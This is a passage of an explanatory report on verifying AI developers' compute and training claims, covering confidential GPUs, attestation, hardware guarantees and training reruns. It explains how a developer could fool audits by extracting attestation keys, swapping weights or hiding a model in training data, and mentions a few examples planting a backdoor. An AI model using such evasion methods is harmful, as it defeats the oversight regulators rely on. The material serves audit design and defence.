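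Speed is the bigger problem for frontier training runs, which use thousands of chips in many servers. A network card can normally read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must travel from the GPU through two CPUs to reach a GPU in another server. For single-GPU machines of the previous generation, Chrapek and colleagues report a speed of 3 gigabytes a second over this detour, compared with 40 without confidential mode. Neither Blackwell study measured the detour's speed. A new standard, TDISP, would remove the detour by bringing both network cards and GPUs inside the protected area. Linux gained its first support for the underlying encryption in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid could not yet use TDISP on their system.

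### How much speed does it cost?

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The cost comes from moving data and commands, so it varies with the job and with the software:

| Job | Chips | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing text, small model | 1 H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Producing text, default settings | 1 B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
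| Producing text, default settings | 1 B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Producing text, adapted software | 1 B200 | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Producing text, large model, well configured | 8 B200s | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 10–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% more time | Asad and Grunseid |

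The large losses occur because commands from the CPU to the GPU take longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found a delay of about 12 microseconds per command. In one test, a model needed about 185 commands for each step of its output, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. To save time, much standard software also copies data while the GPU computes, but in confidential mode the copying holds up the next step. Yin and Wang turned this feature off with a single setting, which cut the loss in one test from 21% to 9%.

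Software cannot remove the overhead as easily in training, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Training the model with 100 billion weights described earlier takes 4.2 million GPU-hours, so an extra 10–13% would add 420,000 to 550,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a million dollars at $2 each. A large developer could tolerate that, but the estimate leaves out the slow connections between servers, which could add far more.

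### Services already in use

Several companies already use attestation to convince customers that the company cannot read their data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Google's Private AI Compute does similar work with Gemini models. WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil also run such services. Gloria Z finds that in all four, the customer's device requests an attestation from the server, checks it, and only then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The companies also publish logs of the software they run or provide other ways to inspect it. A public log makes it harder to secretly give one customer a doctored version.

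An auditor could run the same check as the customer's phone without seeing any customer's data. Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand will pay for most of the technology a regulator needs. But Apple and Google design the AI chips as well as run the services, so an auditor of either company would have to trust a signature from the company being audited.

Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference in 2025. It keeps both the model weights and the customers' prompts encrypted until they reach an environment that has passed attestation. But in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September 2026 and found that none of them offered attested inference through the interfaces that business customers use to reach their models. Ansari expects they could do so within two or three years if a regulator required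 it, and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology.

### A safety test that neither side can see

A prototype from the University of Cambridge comes closest to demonstrating claim A, that a certain job ran certain code. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype, which is meant to test a model when the developer won't hand over the weights and the auditor won't hand over the questions because the developer could use them to train the model to pass.

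Their enclave starts from a public software image and creates a new pair of keys, one secret and one public. It attests to the image and the public key together, so the developer and the auditor know that only this software can decrypt what they send. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the model and the test code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. It then publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one that passed.

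The prototype ran the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with the weights compressed to 4 bits each, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model got 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Compression probably explains most of the difference, because the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on ordinary CPUs without an enclave.

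The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary CPU compared with the GPU; the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs could reduce the total overhead to a factor of five, and the Blackwell measurements suggest it could now be a few percent.

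Compression also leaves a gap in the evidence, because the score measures only the small model. The enclave can attest that it made the small model from the large one, but a developer that sells the large one would still have to show that the two behave alike. With enough confidential GPUs to hold the large model, the auditor could test it directly.

### The right program can still break the rule

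An attestation shows that software with a certain hash started. To conclude that the job followed a rule, an auditor also needs to know that the hash covers everything that affects the program's behaviour, that nothing important changed afterwards, and that the program does what the rule requires.

Gloria Z thinks gaps in the measurement are perhaps the most likely failure, and cites the security firm Trail of Bits, whose audit of WhatsApp's design heavily emphasized them. Programs take instructions from many places besides their own code, including feature flags, environment variables and the command that starts them. Suppose a training program records every job unless a setting turns recording off. If the measurement covers the program but not the setting, the developer can turn off recording and still produce the approved hash without breaking any cryptography.

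Hashing a model carries a similar risk. If the procedure doesn't fix the order of the weights, perhaps because the developer wants to hide the architecture, two models that behave differently may have the same hash. The same can happen if the program hashes the weights before converting them to another format.

A complete measurement at launch can also go out of date. Someone who finds a flaw in the running operating system may be able to replace a program or change a configuration file without altering the launch measurement. Tinfoil addresses this with a small program that runs first and is included in the measurement. The program enforces a configuration file whose hash is also in the measurement, checks the GPUs, and adds the results to the signed report. Designers also leave out anything that could change the system later, such as remote login and tools for installing software.

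The auditor must then connect the hash to code that a person can read. One way to do this is with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a byte-for-byte identical program. This takes work because compilers and packaging tools often insert dates, file paths and other details that differ between machines, and because every tool and library has to be fixed to an exact version. Many projects instead rely on a service, such as GitHub's, to build the program and sign a statement of which source code it used, so the auditor must also trust the company that runs the service.

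Reproducible builds help only if the auditor is allowed to read the source, which a frontier developer will want to keep secret. Gloria Z leaves open whether an auditor can judge such software by seeing only part of it. Keeping the weights and prompts secret should do little harm, since they are only data the program processes, but keeping the program itself secret is more of a problem. One workaround is to put the rule into a small public program that runs the secret code in a sandbox like the one in Attestable Audits. The auditor then has to understand only the public part, provided that the secret code can't escape the sandbox and the rule doesn't depend on what that code does.

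### Reporting a property instead of a hash

An auditor who has never seen a dataset can't learn what it contains from its hash. In property attestation, the enclave instead examines the data or model and signs a statement about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three examples of statements that would suit a regulator: the model got a particular result on a safety test, the training did not use a prohibited dataset, or the total training compute stayed below a threshold.

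Duddu and colleagues built the first general system of this kind, for small models inside Intel's SGX. Its reports share hashes, so an auditor can link them. Suppose three reports show that dataset D contains none of the virology papers on an agreed list, that training on D produced model M, and that M scored 12% on a test of dangerous knowledge. The auditor learns that a model with that score was trained on data that excluded those papers, but sees neither the data nor the model. Computation can't establish some facts, such as who collected the data and whether they had permission. For these, Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates signed by an organisation the auditor trusts.

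Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the idea to large language models, using Intel's TDX and an H100. The training data doesn't fit into protected memory, so the program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, and the developer could swap some of them in the meantime. An ordinary hash of the whole sequence would change with the order, so they hash each record as the program reads it and combine the hashes in a way that gives the same total in any order, much as a sum does. The system covers data preparation, training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), testing and chat sessions. It slowed common operations by less than 11%.

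Developers can also use older GPUs that lack a confidential mode. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a CPU enclave certifies that training followed the rules of differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. The enclave holds the model and applies every weight update. An untrusted GPU does the heavy calculations, and the enclave rechecks a random sample of them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that runs fine-tuning at full speed outside any enclave and rechecks parts of it later.

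Proof that a job has a property is only as informative as the code that tests for it. If the program in the virology example checks only for exact copies, a dataset full of paraphrases will pass. The auditor and developer have to agree on the test in advance, and the auditor has to read its code.

### An enclave that signs only the hours and the model

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 1,000 GPU-hours without revealing anything else about the job. It has a server with eight confidential GPUs. The developer and an auditor agree on a small public program, the wrapper, which runs the secret training code in a sandbox and tracks the time. Each builds the wrapper from its source code, and they get the same measurement.

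On Monday at 9 a.m. the auditor sends a random number. The virtual machine starts, and the wrapper checks the eight GPUs and creates a signing key pair whose private key never leaves the enclave. The CPU signs a report that contains the measurement, the auditor's random number and the public key. After the auditor accepts the report, the wrapper loads the training code and data, which she never receives.

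The job ends on Saturday at 2 a.m., after 113 hours. The wrapper multiplies the hours by eight, hashes the finished weights and signs a statement with two entries: 904 GPU-hours and the hash of the model. The auditor checks the signature against the key in Monday's report. Because the developer runs the host and might try to slow the virtual machine's clock, the auditor also uses her own clock. The job started after she sent the random number and ended before the statement reached her, which limits how long it can have taken.

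If the hardware is sound, she now knows that this model came out of a job that used eight GPUs for no more than 904 GPU-hours. She doesn't know what the same developer did in any unattested virtual machine. The figure is also somewhat inflated, because at the 13% overhead measured for training, the job would have taken only about 800 GPU-hours without confidential mode. Anyone who sets a limit in GPU-hours should therefore specify whether it includes that overhead.

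If the rule set a minimum instead, the wrapper would also have to detect pointless work. It could try to measure how busy the chips were, but confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling because profiling data could leak secrets.

The more serious problem is that the two signed entries don't show where the weights came from. The developer could spend a million GPU-hours training a model elsewhere, load it into the enclave, train it for another eight GPU-hours and receive a valid statement for only those eight. The wrapper should therefore also sign the hash of the starting weights. The auditor can then link successive jobs and add up their compute. If one job took 904 GPU-hours to get from model A to model B, and the next took 300 to get from B to C, the two together took 1,204. The first job in the chain has to start from random weights that the wrapper generated.

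A full-scale run would have to combine many such chains. The 4.2 million GPU-hours in the earlier example would take about two and a half weeks on 10,000 GPUs, or 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. The servers would have to verify one another's reports before exchanging data, and the count would have to stay accurate when failed machines were replaced.

Even with a complete chain, the developer could cheat by hiding a finished model in the training data and having the secret code copy it over the random weights. In the earlier example, the 200 gigabytes of weights would make up only about half a percent of the training data, at four bytes a token. To rule this out, someone the auditor trusts would have to read the training code, or the wrapper would have to apply every change to the weights itself, as the enclave does in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*.

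## How far can the chip makers' signatures be trusted?

An auditor accepts an attestation because its signature matches a key that the chip maker has certified, but she can't tell from the signature who used the key. If the developer obtains the key, or the chip maker signs on the developer's behalf, a false report will pass the same check.

### Who holds the keys?

Each Intel server has its own chain of keys, as described earlier. AMD's processors compute their signing key from a secret in the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the processor hashes this secret repeatedly, with the number of repetitions depending on the firmware version. This is supposed to prevent old firmware with a known security hole from producing the repaired version's key. Nvidia's GPUs also carry their own keys, but the only open-source part of the system is a driver module,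 according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

The chip makers may also be able to sign reports themselves. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) says that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. A 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, suggests that a government could order Intel or AMD to hand over the keys of particular machines. In the United States, the order might also forbid the company to tell anyone. The engineer calls this speculative, but a treaty partner would have to take it seriously. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese auditor checking an American developer would depend on companies that answer to the American government. An American auditor would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

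### What have researchers broken?

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a current Intel server can extract its attestation keys with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team also extracted secret keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on a current AMD server. With the Intel keys, they ran GPU jobs without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

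Attackers don't always need physical access to the server. In 2026, Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's older Milan processors. An attacker with that secret can forge attestation reports for any firmware version. Another team forged reports on AMD servers without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

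The chip makers mostly replied that they don't promise their products will resist physical attacks. Intel reaffirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for the same reason. Nvidia told Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, that physical controls, together with those in Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would involve significant cost trade-offs. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix its current processors with an update, so they will remain vulnerable.

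AMD responded on Milan that no action seemed necessary, because the attack first has to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. But AMD sometimes fixes attacks that it hasn't promised to protect against. In December 2025 it released a fix for a different physical attack, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as out of scope too.

Customers could easily miss these limits. Goodin found that Nvidia advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers" and that Anthropic had described an enclave that "includes protections against physical attacks".

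### The attacker that the chip makers left out

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that with an enclave, one party runs the chip, another (the chip maker) secures it, and a third (the customer) controls the data. Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model makes some sense when a cloud company runs the chip, because a company caught opening its customers' servers would lose far more than it gained.

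A developer with its own data centre can open its servers whenever it likes. In a compute audit, the developer being audited is therefore the attacker that Intel and AMD leave out of scope.

Some blockchain networks let strangers join with their own servers and relied on attestation to keep those strangers honest. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a server or then began to, rather than admitting anyone with a valid attestation.

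With a key extracted from just one server, a developer could itself sign the earlier example's statement of 904 GPU-hours for a model that really took a million. One key is enough because the developer is claiming that the job was small. Inventing a large job is harder if the auditor checks which chip signed each report, because the developer would need a key from every server it claimed to have used, which means 1,250 keys for the 10,000-GPU run described earlier. Extracted keys are therefore most useful for evading a maximum, such as a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

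### Seals, cameras and custody

The auditor can try to find out whether anyone has opened the machines. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest the tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. Data centres typically have the cameras already. An attacker can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to do this unnoticed to a large fraction of a data centre's chips.

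The fraction matters because inspectors would probably check a sample. If the developer opens 50 of 1,250 servers and the inspectors examine 75 at random, they have about a 96% chance of examining at least one opened server. If the developer opens only one, the chance drops to 6%. The inspectors would have to check every machine whose signature they rely on if the developer needs just one key.

Repairs make this harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. Opening a server to repair it breaks its seal, so someone the auditor trusts would have to watch the repair or inspect the server afterwards.

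The auditor could instead hold the machines herself. For a safety test, that might mean one server in a locked room. But whoever holds the server can attack it, and an auditor could use the same cheap equipment to try to steal the developer's model weights. The two sides would therefore need joint custody, with two locks on the door and a camera feed for each side. That is manageable for one server but much harder for a whole training cluster that needs daily repairs.

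### A second signature from the data centre

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company already has custody of them. An ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a second security chip that the cloud company has certified. The auditor checks that both sets of evidence come from the same physical machine. Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel servers in Google's cloud.

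Sakurai's design is simpler. The organisation that holds the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique identification number, and the auditor compares that number with the one in the attestation. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds on Intel servers. An extracted key doesn't help an outsider pass this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The organisation can also withdraw a processor's certificate as soon as it suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker. Intel now ships a similar feature for its own processors.

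Both designs assume the organisation with custody is honest. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party with a reputation to protect, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the developer owns the data centre, the developer would be vouching for itself. Even a separate cloud company may not be disinterested if it owns shares in the developer or depends on the developer's rent.

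Requiring several endorsements would help with this. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and adds a machine only after a majority vote. When the Ritual engineer reviewed it, only the basic level was in operation, in which people check each processor in person. A register for compute audits could require signatures from the cloud company, the auditor and a representative of another state, so all three would have to collude to make a false entry. The extra signatures wouldn't give anyone else access to the weights. However, somebody would still have to visit every server, and the register wouldn't show what happened to a machine after the visit.

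### Open designs for the root of trust

The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its first secrets and controls which firmware may run. In the products described so far, it is largely or wholly proprietary. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source alternatives whose designs anyone can search for mistakes and back doors.

A published design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip that way. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the design. They also consider putting processors from three manufacturers in each device and accepting the answer that at least two of them give, so that a back door in one processor alone couldn't falsify a result.

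Openness does little against a developer who attacks a finished chip. One research project is working on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical irregularities in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those irregularities. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, this part of the project alone is a four-year programme.

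### Guarantee processors and on-chip meters

Petrie and Aarne go furthest in designing hardware for cases where the chip's owner is the suspect. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which adds two parts to an AI chip. A guarantee processor checks the chip's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering.

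In the stronger version of the design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The processor can use this data to count operations across many chips and sign a certificate that the developer followed the rule. The model and the data never leave the device. The auditor doesn't have to trust the AI chip, because the guarantee processor can recheck some of the chip's arithmetic. Repeating the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's power.

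The enclosure may be the harder part. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. These enclosures protect small cryptographic processors, and a version for AI chips would have to let out far more heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has published how much a processor on the main data path would slow the AI chip.

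On-chip metering is a narrower idea: the chip counts its own operations. The cheapest way is to use the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this the weakest option against a cheat, because the counters were designed for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Another design spreads up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that shrinks with use, and stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would add up to at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that so few transistors leave room for defences against physical attack. He suggests using the existing counters where developers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for treaties.

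A trustworthy meter would give strong evidence that a developer had stayed within a limit on total operations. It would not show whether those operations served customers or research, so checking a limit on one category of work would require more evidence.

### How soon could these be ready?

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and "speculative" that nobody has a clear path to building it. These are the ratings that matter most here:

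| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable |
| Registering chips and tracking who has them | Near-term |
| Attestation built on today's commercial enclaves | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

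The Blackwell benchmarks described earlier largely remove one of Ansari's reasons for rating enclaves lower, but Blackwell doesn't address physical access. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype, but it only measures electricity use.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. Counting from April 2026, that puts widespread use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chip maker starts work until flexHEG chips displace older ones at the frontier. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which no longer looks achievable.

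Adding a guarantee processor to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the network card, would be quicker, and other companies could do it without the chip maker. But the processor would be easier to detach or bypass. Ansari also warns that chip-based rules depend on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may no longer be true by the time the mechanisms are ready.

### Why tamper evidence may be enough

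Ansari argues that governments shouldn't wait for a chip nobody can break into, because it is more realistic to require that an attack leave traces inspectors can find later. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, which are meant to detect cheating. A state with a good laboratory can defeat the protection on one chip, but doing the same to thousands would be too expensive to be plausible. The greater danger from a state is a back door that it plants during design or manufacture, since that would affect every chip at once.

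Petrie and Aarne similarly conclude that tamper evidence is enough for checking past work. A party that pretends to comply with an agreement has to cheat unnoticed, and a broken seal would reveal the cheating. If it no longer cared about being noticed, it could refuse further inspections. Hardware that has to prevent future violations needs more, such as a mechanism that permanently disables the chip when someone opens it.

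The argument is convincing for cheating that involves many chips. It is weaker where one extracted key is enough, as in the 904 GPU-hour example. Ansari also expects companies, unlike states, to attack mainly through software, but any company can afford the equipment for a physical attack, which costs less than $1,000. The risk that an employee will expose the cheating is an imperfect deterrent. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the technical changes that let its cars cheat on emissions tests.

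Tamper evidence therefore depends on more than the chip. It works only if someone inspects the seals often enough and the auditor can reject every report from a machine whose seal is broken.

### The December 2026 warning about cryptography

Attestation also depends on the mathematics of signatures. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

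Most attestation keys use ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Intel and AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs all sign their reports with it, though AMD uses the older RSA scheme for certificates higher up its chain. The joint statement doesn't show whether either scheme is affected.

If a signature scheme in one of these chains did fail, it could do much wider damage than an extracted key. Someone who could compute private keys from public ones could forge reports for every chip that used the scheme, without touching a server. Old reports would also lose value because nobody could tell them from later forgeries. An auditor can protect the reports she already holds by dating each one and adding her own post-quantum signature.

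A developer can move its signed log to a post-quantum scheme with a software update. A chip is harder to change, because the first code it runs is in read-only memory that the factory writes once. This code checks the signature on the firmware, and the firmware handles attestation. A chip maker might be able to issue new firmware that derives a post-quantum key from the secret already in the chip. But the chip would still use the old scheme to check firmware signatures, so anyone who could forge one could load different firmware that reports whatever they liked. Replacing the old scheme completely can therefore require replacing the hardware.

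Post-quantum signatures are also larger, and may not fit the memory or message formats of an existing chip. An ECDSA signature in these chains is 64 or 96 bytes, while one under NIST's main post-quantum signature standard is about 2,400 to 4,600 bytes. Petrie and Aarne want guarantee processors to use quantum-secure signatures from the start, and cite work on adding them to OpenTitan's start-up checks. The tiny metering blocks would be harder to adapt, because their design permanently wires ECDSA circuits and public keys into the chip.

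Petrie and Aarne cite figures suggesting that a generation of AI chips remains useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Even if every chip launched from January 2027 had a post-quantum root of trust, developers could still be using older chips for frontier work in late 2030.

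## Can past jobs be checked by running a sample of them again?

An auditor who doubts the chip makers' signatures can check a job by running part of it again, which researchers call recomputation. If the developer says that certain code and data turned one version of a model into the next, the auditor can run the same code on the same data and compare the results. This doesn't depend on a secret key inside a chip, but the job has to give the same result twice, which AI chips don't guarantee. The job also has to be run somewhere nobody can learn the developer's secrets.

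### How a rerun works

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on one batch of data, and developers regularly save a checkpoint so that they can resume after a crash. According to *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a checkpoint used for an audit must contain not only the weights but also the averages of past adjustments that determine how far each weight moves next, the state of the random number generator, and the current position in the data and the training schedule. If any of these is missing, the rerun may diverge from the original training.

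Before training, the developer commits to the code, the settings, the dataset and the random seeds that fix the order of the data. During the run, it commits to each checkpoint. The auditor then picks a segment, which is the stretch of training between two checkpoints. Someone loads the first checkpoint, repeats the steps with the committed data and compares the result with the second checkpoint. *SciCheck* (2026) selects segments using a random value that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. It does this after each pass through the data, so the developer can then delete the other checkpoints.

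Xia and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps and planted three lies. The checking program drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven it examined. It rejected the eighth, step 35, because the record gave the size of the weight update as zero and the rerun gave 0.085. By then it had rerun 34 steps in 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two lies caught them.

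### From proof-of-learning to exact replay

Jia and colleagues proposed the first well-known version, proof-of-learning, in 2021. They designed it to settle disputes over who owned a model, since a thief who had copied the finished weights wouldn't have the checkpoints that led to them. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, reruns the training between some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and accepts any result within a small distance of the recorded one. Later studies showed that an attacker could forge records that passed these checks.

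*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea to catch large training runs that break a rule. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it. The developer keeps the copy. Inspectors later check a random sample of chips for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, they ask the developer for the training transcript, which contains the settings, data and checkpoints that produced those weights. The developer can't swap in weights from a permitted run just before a snapshot because it doesn't know when the next one will come.

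Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Doing that much work in 30 days takes about 3,900 chips at full speed, or 3.9% of the developer's chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that works on the run for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot of it. A randomly chosen chip has a 3.7% chance of holding evidence, so inspectors need to examine about 62 chips a month to have a 90% chance of finding some. These odds apply only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first 10²⁵ operations doesn't prove a violation. The developer could have stopped there.

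For runs of about that size anywhere in the world, Shavit assumed a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The scheme needs transcripts that are harder to forge than those of proof-of-learning because a developer, unlike a thief who has only the finished model, knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. Shavit left this problem open but suggested some defences. If every run must start from weights generated from a short random seed, the developer can't pass off one long run as several short ones. If the developer must also commit to its data before training, it can't tailor the data to a snapshot that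 doesn't exist yet. Committing to data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during training.

Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which adds a test for signs that the model was trained on the declared data. A model predicts a text somewhat better just after training on it. So if the transcript places a batch between two checkpoints, the model's predictions should improve more from the first checkpoint to the second on that batch than on text it wasn't trained on. The auditor only has to run the model, which takes less compute than training it. The test works best against a developer that declares data it didn't use. Undeclared data are harder to find, and Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour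 that a particular input sets off).

Donaghy and colleagues used exact replay instead. They released a model with 1.6 billion weights, all its pretraining data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun any training step on a single ordinary computer and should get exactly the same bits. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so they want many people to certify different steps. This gives the public much stronger evidence than a transcript that only roughly matches, but it requires publishing the weights, data and code, which frontier developers want to hide.

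### A single false step

The sampling formula used earlier for log entries works less well here, because each training step builds on the one before. Suppose that during a run of 100,000 steps, a developer replaces its weights once with those of a better model it trained elsewhere. Every later step starts from the new weights and reproduces correctly when rerun. As Xia and colleagues note, a check of individual steps rejects only the step where the swap happened. An auditor who reruns 100 random steps has a 0.1% chance of picking that step.

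The verifier can improve her odds of catching a substituted model by comparing neighbouring checkpoints, which requires no training. A substitution would normally show up as a jump far larger than any ordinary update, and proof-of-learning already prioritised checking the largest updates. The developer could spread the change over thousands of small steps, but a random sample would then be more likely to include a false step.

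Xia and colleagues measured how much such hints help. They ranked steps by how unusual their reported losses (the model's errors) and update sizes were, and checked the top 15% more often. In runs of 200 steps, this group contained 60% of the steps in which they had quadrupled the learning rate, but at most 20% of those in which they had skipped an update. In another test, compared with purely random checks, this method cut audit time by 49% and 67% when learning rates had been changed, but increased it by 38% when updates had been skipped. They chose the sample sizes using the locations of the false steps, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

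The developer could also hide the better model in its training code or data, as in the enclave example earlier, and then even the false step would rerun correctly. *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses the code by requiring the training program to have a description too short to contain a model's weights. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as a problem that needs research.

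Even a perfect match, like an attestation, provides no evidence about the developer's other jobs. For example, the developer may have trained ten failed versions of the model first.

### Why the same job can give different results

Computers round most of a model's numbers after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a GPU splits a long sum among thousands of units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

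Small differences can grow because each step starts from the result of the last. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes short test runs with the same starting model and random seed. The runs' losses matched for the first two steps and differed from the third step onward.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why rerunning a job can give different results. Some GPU programs add partial results in whatever order they arrive, which can change from run to run. Most use a fixed order, but it depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip handles together. An auditor can reproduce a fixed order if the developer has recorded those conditions. Nobody can reliably reproduce an order of arrival, so the developer has to avoid programs that depend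 on it.

### The price of an exact match

An auditor could allow for small differences. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the weight adjustments computed from the data, and sets its tolerance according to how much they vary in practice. SciCheck measures the distance between the rerun's final weights and the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. But a developer could hide a small deliberate change within the tolerance and repeat it step after step. Xia and colleagues therefore require an exact match.

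In 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* achieved exact matches between training runs on three types of Nvidia GPU. The trainer calculates with more precision than the model needs, rounds after each stage and logs rounding decisions for the auditor's chip to follow. "Optimistic" means the auditor reruns a job only if someone suspects cheating. If the final results differ, the two sides can compare checkpoints from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half where the results diverged, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, 17 comparisons find the first step where the results differ.

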